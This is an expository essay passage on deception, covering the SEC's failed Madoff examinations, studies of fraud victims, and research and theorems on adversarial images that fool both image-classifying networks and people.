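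After Alpha, the memorandum in the CIA file told American officials that the Defense Department's own secret psychic project was safe from such tricks. It gave two good reasons: an outside monitor was present, and nobody disclosed the targets until the data were recorded. Its third reason, that the project's psychics had "extremely high ethical standards", was weak, because Phillips had also trusted his subjects completely.

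### The examinations of Madoff's fund

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, confessed in December 2008 to running a multibillion-dollar Ponzi scheme, in which a manager pays existing investors with money from new ones and invents the profits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had repeatedly looked into his business and found no fraud. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, explained to the US Senate how the agency had missed the scheme. His team had searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people.

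The SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", the 2005 version of the most detailed complaint, listed about 30 warning signs. Madoff reported steady profits that his simple strategy could not have produced, and he claimed to trade more options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) than the market could supply. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations. Its staff caught Madoff in contradictions almost at once, but they asked him to explain and accepted his answers.

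His explanations were worthless as evidence because he could adapt them to each question. Records held by a third party could have settled the matter, and SEC staff several times came close to getting them.

| Inquiry | Independent source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of brokers | Obtained its records from Madoff instead of from the company |
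| First examination of 2004–2005 | NASD, then the brokers' self-regulatory body | Drafted a request for trading data but did not send it, because reviewing the data would take too long |
| Second examination of 2004–2005 | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
| Investigation of 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on the date in question, and took no further steps |
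| Investigation of 2006 | European firms that were supposedly his trading partners | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

Madoff gave the investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company. According to Benefits Canada, he expected them to catch him in 2006 and was "astonished" when they did not check.

A small sample would go a long way in a check of this kind. Suppose that a manager has invented a share f of his reported trades. An examiner picks n of them at random and asks an outside body whether they took place. The probability that every one turns out to be genuine is

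(1 − f)ⁿ.

If one trade in ten is false, checking 29 trades gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. Madoff invented nearly all of his clients' trades, so checking a handful should have been enough. But his firm also ran a real business buying and selling shares, and some genuine trades would have turned up in the records, so examiners needed to compare volumes. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes how outside experts repeated parts of the two later examinations with independent data and found the discrepancy. The experts already knew about the fraud, and they concluded only that the comparison would have raised a serious warning sign that, with further inquiry, would probably have exposed the scheme. They nevertheless recommended that examiners always verify a sample of trades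 with a third party.

Kotz describes the teams as relatively inexperienced, so this was not simply a case of brilliant people being outwitted. They also looked for the wrong crime. One team concentrated on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of customers' orders, and Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* quotes the supervisor's reason: "that was the area of expertise for my crew." Similarly, the radiologists who missed a breast tumour had been searching for lung nodules. Two SEC offices were also examining Madoff at the same time without knowing it, until he mentioned it to one of them.

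Several private firms did better than the SEC, although they could not compel Madoff to hand over anything. They asked whether his claimed results were possible and who could have been on the other side of his options trades. They found no good answer and did not invest. Other investors had doubts but were reassured because the SEC had examined him and found no fraud, which Madoff was quick to mention. The failed examinations therefore left some investors more exposed than if the SEC had never examined him.

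### Whether ability protects

These cases show that able people can be deceived, but not whether ability lowers the risk. Finding that out would require comparing how common such ability is among victims and non-victims.

Some surveys suggest that ability doesn't protect people from fraud and may even make them more vulnerable. In 2006 the Consumer Fraud Research Group, working for the NASD's education foundation, reported that victims of investment fraud answered close to 60% of financial literacy questions correctly, compared with about 40% for non-victims. According to Holy Kaw's *7 psychological principles of scam artists* (2010), a University of Exeter study for Britain's Office of Fair Trading found that scam victims are often professionals or successful business people and are not generally poor decision-makers. The Exeter psychologists also found that victims often knew more than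 average about the subject of the scam, and suggested that this knowledge had made them overconfident, much as Goffman would have expected.

The typical victim varies with the type of fraud, however. A larger survey by the AARP Foundation in 2011 compared more than 700 victims with about 1,500 members of the public aged 50 and over. Victims of investment fraud tended to be well-educated men with good incomes, whereas victims of lottery scams tended to be older, poorer and less educated. Engels, Kumar and Philip (2020), in *Financial literacy and fraud detection*, found that people whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud, a real but modest benefit.

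Among older people, lower cognitive ability does seem to raise the risk of being scammed. James, Boyle and Bennett (2014) studied 639 older Americans without dementia and found that those with poorer cognition and lower financial and health literacy were more susceptible to scams. They measured susceptibility with a short questionnaire, so the result concerns attitudes and habits more than actual losses. Judges and colleagues (2017) asked 151 older adults about real experiences of fraud. The victims had lower cognitive ability on average and scored lower on a personality scale of honesty and humility. The personality result fits the principle that swindlers exploit the victim's own dishonesty. Boyle and colleagues (2019) studied 935 older people and found that those who were less wary of scams were more likely to develop Alzheimer's dementia over the following years, so declining judgement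 about strangers may be an early sign of the disease.

The bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself, helps explain why able people might not protect themselves from deception. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, asked 482 undergraduates how prone they and others were to common errors of judgement. The gap between the two ratings was at least as large among students with higher test scores as among the rest. A large gap can be accurate, since some people really are less biased than average, but the students who reported small gaps were no better at avoiding the errors. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) later built a more reliable scale and found that the blind spot was largely separate from intelligence. The finding that intelligence doesn't remove the blind spot has therefore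 held up, but the claim that clever people are especially blind to their own biases is doubtful, and neither study tested how people respond to a swindler.

A strong objection to arguing from victims is that they are not a representative sample. Famous cases are selected because a deceived professor makes a better story than one who hung up. Surveys of known victims have a similar problem, because swindlers approach people who have money to invest. Suppose that 1,000 people are financially literate and 1,000 are not. Swindlers approach 600 of the first group and deceive 5% of them, which makes 30 victims. They approach 200 of the second group and deceive 10%, which makes 20. A survey comparing victims with non-victims would then make financial literacy look harmful, even though it halves the chance that an approach succeeds.

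This could explain much of the 2006 result, and the objection seems to me to refute any claim that ability is useless against fraud.

It does not weaken the narrower claim that no known level of ability makes people safe, since one well-documented case is enough to establish that. Selection is also part of the threat, because a swindler who can approach thousands of people does not need to fool a typical one and may do best by finding the few who are overconfident, lonely or in a hurry at the time.

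### Refusing to follow the argument

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a defence that does not depend on being clever, which is to keep to the conventional view in fields one does not know well. In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), he recalls being convinced by the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around imaginary cosmic disasters. The rebuttals then convinced him that Velikovsky was obviously wrong, and Velikovsky's replies won him back. He concluded that finding an argument convincing in an unfamiliar field told him almost nothing about whether it was true, so he stopped trying to judge such arguments. The name comes from experiments in which animals that could not escape electric shocks eventually stopped trying.

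Bayes' rule shows when this policy is right. In terms of odds,

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(argument this convincing if the claim is true) / P(argument this convincing if the claim is false).

If a skilled persuader could argue equally convincingly for either side, a convincing argument is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so it should not change the listener's odds. A listener who starts by giving the claim a 1% chance of being true, and wrongly treats the argument as 20 times likelier if the claim is true, will raise that chance to about 17%. A few more such arguments will make the listener nearly certain. The listener can reason perfectly at each step and still be deceived, because the error is forgetting that someone chose the arguments.

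Alexander thinks that most people already behave this way and that it protects them. He thinks people with a talent for argument are at greater risk because they have learned to act on conclusions they cannot refute. He bases this on experience and offers no data. His view fits the mark in the wire, who would have kept his money if he had refused to bet with strangers, however good the scheme sounded.

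The policy has a drawback, as egg rejection did for the reed warblers. It shuts out true arguments along with false ones, and someone who applied it everywhere would never learn anything surprising. Alexander accepts this and still trusts his own judgement in subjects he knows well. The Madoff case shows how much harm the policy can do. The SEC's investigators did not understand the analysis in the most detailed complaint, and they disbelieved it almost immediately. Refusing to be persuaded left them with their starting assumption that a respected figure in the industry was probably honest. They could have tested that assumption by asking the Depository Trust Company, without having to decide who argued better.

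## 2018 to 2020: the first adversarial images tested on people

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI research group Google Brain, tried to mislead people with images designed to fool neural networks. They could not compute a gradient for the human brain, so they built the images using only the networks, without feedback from people, and relied on the effect transferring to humans.

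There were already signs that this might work. Other researchers had found that an image built to fool five networks at once was more likely to fool a sixth than an image built to fool only one. Images that still fooled a network when rotated or rescaled also tended to look more meaningful to people. For example, a photograph of a cat optimised in this way to pass for a computer had acquired details that looked like computer parts.

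### An attack on ten networks at once

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used to train image classifiers. They chose three pairs of familiar categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they searched for a perturbation that would make ten networks label it as the other category in its pair.

Let P(target | X) be the probability of the wrong label for image X, combined across the ten networks by a geometric mean. The search minimised J(X) = −log P(target | X) by the usual gradient method, moving each colour value by 2 steps out of 255 per round and trimming ("clip") to a budget of 32:

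Xₙ₊₁ = clip(Xₙ − 2 · sign(∇J(Xₙ))).

A pixel value needs at least 16 rounds to reach the limit of 32 steps. That limit is large for an attack on machines, and viewers could see that the pictures had been altered. The researchers kept only the images that fooled all ten networks.

They also put a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so the layer blurred each image more towards its edges. They based the amount of blur on measurements from macaque monkeys and the viewer's distance from the screen. Without this layer, the search might have relied on fine detail that people could not see. The gradient could pass through the layer, so every round of the search accounted for the blur.

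Before testing people, the researchers tried the images on two networks they had not used in the search. The attack succeeded on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the pair of categories. One of the two networks had undergone adversarial training, but this did not help it resist the attack. Both were closely related to the ten networks used in the search, so transferring the attack to them was easier than transferring it to people.

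The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A photograph about 15 centimetres wide appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, followed for 20 milliseconds each. Participants then had a little over two seconds to press a button for one of two labels, such as "cat" or "dog". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

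The short exposure made small effects measurable. People with plenty of time classify ordinary cats and dogs almost perfectly, so a slight bias towards the wrong answer would rarely change their response. The researchers also hoped that brief viewing would make human vision work more like the networks they had attacked, which process an image in a single pass.

### What the controls ruled out

People make some mistakes when they see a photograph for only 63 milliseconds, even if it is unaltered. The researchers compressed the brightness range of every photograph to leave room for the perturbation, then included the originals in the test to measure this baseline. Extra errors on the adversarial images would show that the perturbation had some effect, but any visual clutter might also have caused extra errors.

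To test whether the perturbations caused errors just by cluttering the image, the researchers flipped each one upside down before adding it to its photograph. A flipped perturbation has the same strength and nearly the same texture, but no longer lines up with the features of the picture. It pushed the two test networks to the target label on at most 1.5% of images. If people make more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, the strength of the disturbance can't explain the difference.

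The original perturbation might still work by hiding the parts of a dog that distinguish it from a cat, so another condition used images for which neither answer was right. In a cat-or-dog session, for example, someone might see an aeroplane that the program had altered towards "dog", this time with a budget of 40 steps. If the perturbation only degraded the image, viewers would have no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat" and would choose the target half the time.

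A conference reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that cats and dogs look alike in a brief glimpse. That resemblance could explain a high error rate in every condition, but not why people favored the answer an image had been altered towards, because the researchers had altered equal numbers of images towards each answer.

### How large the effect was

When neither answer was right, people chose the target significantly more than half the time in all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. When the right answer was available, most participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on the originals or the flipped versions. The difference between adversarial and flipped images was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

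Veerabadran and colleagues, a larger team that included all seven original researchers, later published figures for an experiment with the same design and the same limit on how much each image could be changed. It also had 38 participants and may well use the same data. Of the participants, 35 saw the pets, 32 the vegetables and 24 the spiders and snakes. Their average error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial images than for flipped ones (95% confidence interval), a moderate effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. In 2018, the two test networks were between 72 and 89 points less accurate on adversarial images than on flipped ones.

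A few images misled people much more often than average. All seven people who glimpsed one altered image of a dog called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the original and one of six for the flipped version. But the researchers picked this example from hundreds of images, and with so few viewers per image, some extreme results are likely by chance.

Response times also fit the idea that the perturbation added misleading features. When neither answer was right, people responded fastest to the pair with the strongest bias and slowest to the pair with the weakest, possibly because a more effective perturbation made them more confident. When the right answer was available, they responded more slowly to adversarial images than to the others, perhaps because the real and added features conflicted. Only two of these comparisons were statistically significant, so this evidence is weak.

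### What more time changes

With more time, people mostly saw the images correctly. In a talk on the experiment, Elsayed and colleagues gave the example of an altered spider. Of the six people who saw it briefly, four called it a snake, but none of the 13 who later looked at it without a time limit did. They concluded that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, and that people are much more robust than the networks even when rushed.

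The design partly guaranteed this result. The researchers chose the largest perturbation that left the category clear to an unhurried viewer, because they needed that viewer's answer to decide what counted as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that anyone trying to fool people with no time limit will need a better standard than what people say they see. The researchers therefore did not search for the image most likely to fool someone with time to look.

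Some of the effect remained when Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to view the cat and dog images. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for flipped ones. The researchers accept that the perturbation may have covered informative parts of some photographs, which may also explain some of the errors in the brief version.

Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations for why time helps, and thought feedback was the likely one. The networks they attacked are feedforward, meaning that signals travel once from input to output. The visual cortex also has feedback connections, which let later stages of processing influence earlier ones and outnumber the feedforward connections many times over. This feedback may correct a misleading first impression within a fraction of a second, and the masks may have cut it short.

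*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) supports the last step. It describes a recurrent network, in which signals circulate for many time steps, that had to recognise partly hidden objects. The network identified 58% correctly when a mask appeared after 256 time steps, but only 37% when the mask appeared after two. Masks impair people's recognition of such objects in a similar way. The pictures weren't designed to fool the network, so the experiment shows that feedback helps with difficult inputs, but not that it helps with adversarial ones.

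The other explanation is that people with time to look are vulnerable too, but to different images. An attack on feedforward networks finds the weaknesses of a single pass, while an attack on a network more like the brain might find images that keep fooling people however long they look. The second of Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks had a hidden weakness of this kind.

Another reviewer suggested measuring how performance changes with the time limit. This would not separate the two explanations, because both predict fewer errors with longer viewing. But it could help show whether feedback is responsible at all, since longer viewing also lets people move their eyes and reason about what they see. For example, researchers could show the image for 63 milliseconds without masks, which would let feedback continue but prevent a second look.

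To distinguish between the explanations, researchers need to attack a system that has feedback. If the system is a machine, the attacker can have white-box access. Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which recurrent connections made networks more robust, which gives the first explanation some support. These results need careful interpretation, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, as one did against Nayebi and Ganguli's brain-inspired network. To test people, researchers can build images against more brain-like networks and show them without a time limit. If the images fooled people, the second explanation would be right, but if they didn't, the question would remain open because the networks might still be too different from the brain.

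Later work gives the second explanation some support. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, common attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, produced images that fooled people even when they had enough time. The paper concludes that making networks more human-like will not solve the problem of adversarial images. However, the photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacks may have changed what some of them show. Veerabadran and colleagues also found small biases in people who could look at larger photographs for as long as they liked.

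The choice between the two explanations has practical consequences. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that if even the brain cannot resist such attacks, engineers should perhaps put less effort into making each component robust and more into designing systems that stay secure when a component is fooled. A difference of a few percentage points when people saw the images briefly was not enough to show which explanation is right.

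### Whether people and networks see the same things

A transfer attack on people can work only if people and networks respond to some of the same features. The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, published in its final form in 2019. They collected images that other researchers had built to fool networks and, in seven of their eight experiments, asked people to guess how a machine had labeled each image. They recruited 1,800 people online.

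The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns of shapes and colours that a program had evolved until AlexNet classified them as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from those of the other 47 patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhou and Firestone then made the task harder. They had participants choose between AlexNet's top two labels for the same pattern, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob, and later among all 48 labels. In one version they asked only "What is this?", without mentioning a machine, and the results hardly changed. They also tested pictures that looked like television static, altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects such as an orange whose surface texture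 made a network classify it as a power drill. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), University of Bristol psychologists Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed what this meant. They reanalysed the data and calculated how often people had chosen the machine's label. The table shows their averages next to the original figures.

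| Images and choice offered | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
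| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures answer different questions. The share of participants above chance shows that the agreement was widespread, while the average shows how strong it was. In the experiments with 48 labels, someone who guessed at random on all 48 trials would match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. For a person choosing blindly, the probability of k matches is

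C(48, k) · (1/48)ᵏ · (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ.

This gives about 37% for exactly one match and 26% for two or more. By this method, 26% + ½ · 37%, or about 45%, of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. The reported 88% and 90% are well above that, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on even half of the patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape. People would average 74% with two labels if they could rule out the random label on 48% of trials and guessed on the rest. To test this, the researchers took ten of the 48 patterns and offered 200 people four labels for each. For half of the participants, the three wrong labels came at random from the original list. For the other half, the wrong labels were chosen to share some visible feature with the pattern.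 For example, AlexNet had labelled a pattern with a bright orange curve as a volcano, and this group's alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong answers were picked at random and 28.5% of the time when the experimenters selected them. Guessing would give 25%. The patterns were the same in both conditions, so the choice of wrong answers accounts for most of the agreement above chance. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label, with 999 alternatives available.

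The choice of images mattered just as much. The program that evolved the patterns had produced five for each category, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which looked most and least like the object. New participants, given four labels to choose from, chose the network's label well above chance for the patterns judged most like the object and below chance for those judged least like it, although the network's confidence was the same for both. In another experiment, the researchers made their own static-like images and asked people which of three showed a given object. People did no better than chance on any image.

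Dujmović and colleagues dispute Zhou and Firestone's point about the limits of human eyesight. They argue that the same program produced both the patterns that people matched and the ones they did not, and that there is no reason to think only the second kind relied on detail people can't see. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but disregard. The reply is convincing for these images, but not for perturbations as small as the one in the altered panda.

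Some of Dujmović and colleagues' choices lowered agreement, just as random labels had raised it. They deliberately picked confusing competing labels, so their test is closer to a worst case, whereas random labels measure something like an average case. I think the harder test is fairer for the claim that people classify the images as the network does, because the network's label had to outrank every alternative. The random-label test is good evidence for the weaker claim that the images contain some features that people associate with the label.

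Their last experiment is the most relevant to attempts to fool people. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to think an adversarial image resembles its target when it has visible changes and transfers well between systems. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks classified the same way with high confidence. People again agreed with the networks more than chance would predict when given random labels, but less than chance would predict when given competing labels, even though any two networks agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. The researchers had first removed patterns that depicted their category, which lowers the score, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. An image that fools many networks therefore may not influence people. Elsayed and colleagues also optimised their attack against ten networks,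 and its effect may have been small partly because such networks are poor models of human vision.

People can agree with a machine's label without being fooled. As Zhou and Firestone point out, people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, while the networks had to choose the best label from a fixed list. Participants in the digit experiment could not give their first impression and had to choose among the nine other digits, so someone who guessed the machine's answer every time could still have read every digit correctly.

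## 2018 to 2021: theorems on whether every classifier can be fooled

Experiments give only a lower bound on how vulnerable people are. From 2018, several groups of researchers instead tried to determine mathematically whether small perturbations must fool every classifier. Their theorems make no exception for more intelligent classifiers, because they define a classifier as any rule that gives each image a label. This includes a neural network, a brain and a printed list of answers.

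### Why most points lie near an edge

The theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a region of such a space is not tiny, almost every point lies in or near it.

Tossing 10,000 coins shows why. Each possible result is a row of heads and tails, which is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and the distance between two rows is the number of coins that differ. The rows with more than 5,000 heads form a region that holds about half of all rows. The number of heads has a standard deviation of only 50, so about 98% of rows have at least 4,900 heads. Turning about 100 tails to heads, or 1% of the coins, is therefore enough to move almost any row outside the region into it. With 100 coins the same move takes about 10% of them, and with a million coins only 0.1%. As with the altered digits, the changes must be well chosen, because random ones mostly cancel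 out.

A designer cannot improve on a border set by the count of heads. No region of the same size has fewer rows within 100 coins of it than the region this border marks off. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a type of result that identifies the region whose surroundings grow most slowly as one moves outwards. Such inequalities are related to the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible boundary.

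### What accuracy buys in the Gaussian case

The same reasoning gives exact numbers if inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, in which every value varies independently along a bell curve. Measure distances in standard deviations of a single value. Suppose that a classifier errs whenever a certain weighted sum of the values is too high, with weights whose squares add up to 1. That sum also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If 1% of inputs are errors, the threshold must lie 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, because 1% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Half of all inputs have a sum above the middle, so each of them is within 2.33 of an error. By the isoperimetric inequality, an error region of any other shape is at least as close to half of the inputs. In general, if a share p of inputs are errors, then

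median distance to the nearest error ≤ −Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical Gaussian input of that size has length √150,528 ≈ 388.

| Share of inputs that are errors | Half of inputs are at least this close to an error | As a share of typical length | 99% of inputs are at least this close |
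|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.6% | 4.65 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 1.0% | 6.05 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 1.2% | 7.08 |
| One in a billion | 6.00 | 1.5% | 8.32 |

Under this assumption, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the nearest error by only 60%. Cutting it from 1% to one in a billion multiplies the distance by 2.6. A mind could therefore become much more capable on ordinary inputs and, unless it never erred, still have an error close to almost every input it sees.

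### Two theorems and their assumptions

Images do not look like Gaussian noise, so researchers tried to prove similar results under weaker assumptions. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, scaled each colour value to run from 0 to 1, which places every possible image inside a cube with as many dimensions as there are values. They considered any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of real images of that class, compared with a density of 1 if they were spread evenly over the cube. With a correction that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, made to the published formula, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

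1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

If the images were spread evenly, a perturbation of length 1 would be enough for 99.3% of them. The longest distance across the cube is 388 for 224-by-224 images, and the smallest budget discussed earlier for such images, 2 steps out of 255, allows a perturbation of length 3. Unlike the Gaussian result, this one does not require the classifier to make errors on ordinary images. But it depends heavily on U, and the guarantee disappears when real images are concentrated in a small enough part of the cube.

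*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a generator produces natural images from d random Gaussian numbers, which might control things like lighting or the features of an object. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. If moving the numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, then at least 83% of images are within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. On the paper's scale, a typical image has a length of about √d, so with L = 1 and d = 10,000, a distance of 2L is about 2% of that length. The altered image is one that the generator could have produced, so it need not look like a photograph with noise added.

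Another theorem in the paper covers perturbations that transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, and no label is too common, then at least 83% − 2δ of images have a perturbation of length 2L that changes both classifiers' answers. For a person and a network that disagree on 5% of photographs, that would be at least 73%. This would justify using networks to find perturbations that fool people, although the theorem gives no method for finding the shared perturbation and does not guarantee that the person and the network will give the same wrong answer.

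Fawzi and colleagues noted that their result applied to human vision. They concluded that either small perturbations can fool people or no smooth generator with many dimensions can describe natural images, but they did not claim to know which is true.

Their measurements make the first option less pressing. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they estimated that a perturbation of 10% of an image's length must be enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. About 0.02% was enough to fool the ordinary networks they tested, and 0.2% was enough for one with adversarial training. The theorem therefore leaves room for a classifier about 50 times as robust as the best one they tested, and it cannot explain why the networks were so fragile.

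### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a link between adversarial images and a more ordinary weakness, errors on photographs with random Gaussian noise added. Because the added noise is Gaussian, the calculation above applies to noisy copies of a photograph without any assumption about photographs themselves. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier misclassifies a share p of the copies, half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error.

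For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and noise with σ = 0.1 moves it by about 5.54. If the classifier misreads 1% of the noisy copies, half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an image it misreads, which is less than a twentieth of the distance the noise moved them.

The theorem does not cover the clean photograph, which is a single point and might lie far from every error. Ford and colleagues therefore tested clean photographs by finding the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time on each one, then searching for the nearest error with a gradient attack. In most cases the error was about as far away as it would be for a classifier with a flat border. In their example, noise of length 31.4 made a network label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The flat-border formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found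 one at 0.189.

This makes the altered panda of 2014 less surprising, because a network that errs occasionally in heavy noise will normally also misclassify some images very close to the clean one. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model which still makes errors on randomly corrupted images will not be secure against an adversary. Several published defences that later turned out not to work had also failed to reduce errors in noise, so testing them on noisy images would have exposed them with little effort. The link is imperfect, since one network adversarially trained on handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better but did not improve in noise.

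### How far real photographs escape

The obvious objection to the inevitability theorems is that natural images are not distributed like Gaussian noise. Average brightness illustrates the difference. In random static at 224 by 224 pixels, with every value equally likely, the standard deviation of average brightness between pictures is only about 0.07% of the range. Raising every value by 8 steps out of 255 shifts the average by 3.1%, which is more than 40 standard deviations. Real photographs vary much more in brightness, from snow scenes to streets at night. If a classifier made all its errors on the brightest photographs, most others would be much too dark for an 8-step change to make them as bright as the ones it gets wrong.

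Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this idea into a measurement by looking for a region that contains at least a given share of a real dataset but has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. Such a region represents the errors of a hypothetical classifier whose mistakes are as hard as possible to exploit. On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.9% of the test images, which grew to 18.1% when they added every image that could be moved into it by changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A classifier with an error rate of about 6% on ordinary images and 18% under attack is therefore geometrically possible.

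Mahloujifar and colleagues compared their hypothetical classifier with a real network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had produced by adversarial training. The real network got 12.7% of ordinary images wrong and 53.0% wrong under attack. Even when allowed a similar rate of ordinary errors, the hypothetical classifier got only 29.2% wrong under attack. For handwritten digits the gap was much smaller, 8.3% for the hypothetical classifier against 10.7% for the trained network, which suggested that the trained network was already close to the limit.

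Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) overturned that suggestion in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They searched for regions with a single flat border instead of the more complicated shapes used in 2019. They first checked the method on artificial Gaussian data, where the correct answer was 84.13%, and obtained 84.18%. On CIFAR-10, they found a region that grew from 5.2% to only 6.3%, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method. For digits under the usual budget, their region grew from about 1.3% to 1.8%. These figures can only overstate the limit, because a better search might find a region that grows less.

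Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of the networks' vulnerability on these datasets. This seems right for the budgets they tested, but it concerns only what geometry allows. They built the imaginary classifier by assuming they knew every image's correct label, then inserting errors in a convenient place. It may be impossible to learn such a classifier from examples, and neither study shows that anyone could.

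### Whether higher resolution makes the problem worse

CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and the theorems are supposed to become stronger as dimensions increase. But Shafahi and colleagues had already found a reason to doubt that larger images are necessarily harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the attainable robustness stays the same once the perturbation is scaled to match. Networks trained in the ordinary way were still easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Since the task was no harder to defend, the extra weakness must have come from the training. CIFAR-10, however, was much harder to defend than digits enlarged to almost the same number of values. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, and describe the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable as ill-posed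 unless one specifies the data, the adversary and the measure of distance.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and computer-generated pictures, each at several resolutions. They estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. At 96 by 96 pixels, an image has 27,648 values, and the average box for a type of seed had a volume of about exp(−2.91 × 27,648), or 1 divided by a number with almost 35,000 digits. U must be at least as large as that divisor. The formula above would then guarantee nothing until the perturbation reached a length of about 160, and the longest distance across the cube is 166. The volume estimate may be too low, because the researchers produced most of the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals per class, and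 real seeds surely vary more. But the box would have to be larger by an enormous factor for the formula to guarantee anything about small perturbations.

Yet the networks became easier to fool at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four designs, with and without defences, and compared the most robust one at each resolution. Going from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels reduced the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for generated pictures. The researchers leave open whether the cause is how geometry interacts with real data or how the networks are designed.

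Unlike the theorems of 2018, a result by Pal and colleagues gives conditions under which a robust classifier exists. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined to a part of the cube that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier is guaranteed to exist. Real images seem to meet the first condition, but nobody knows how to check the second for natural photographs.

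### What carries over to people

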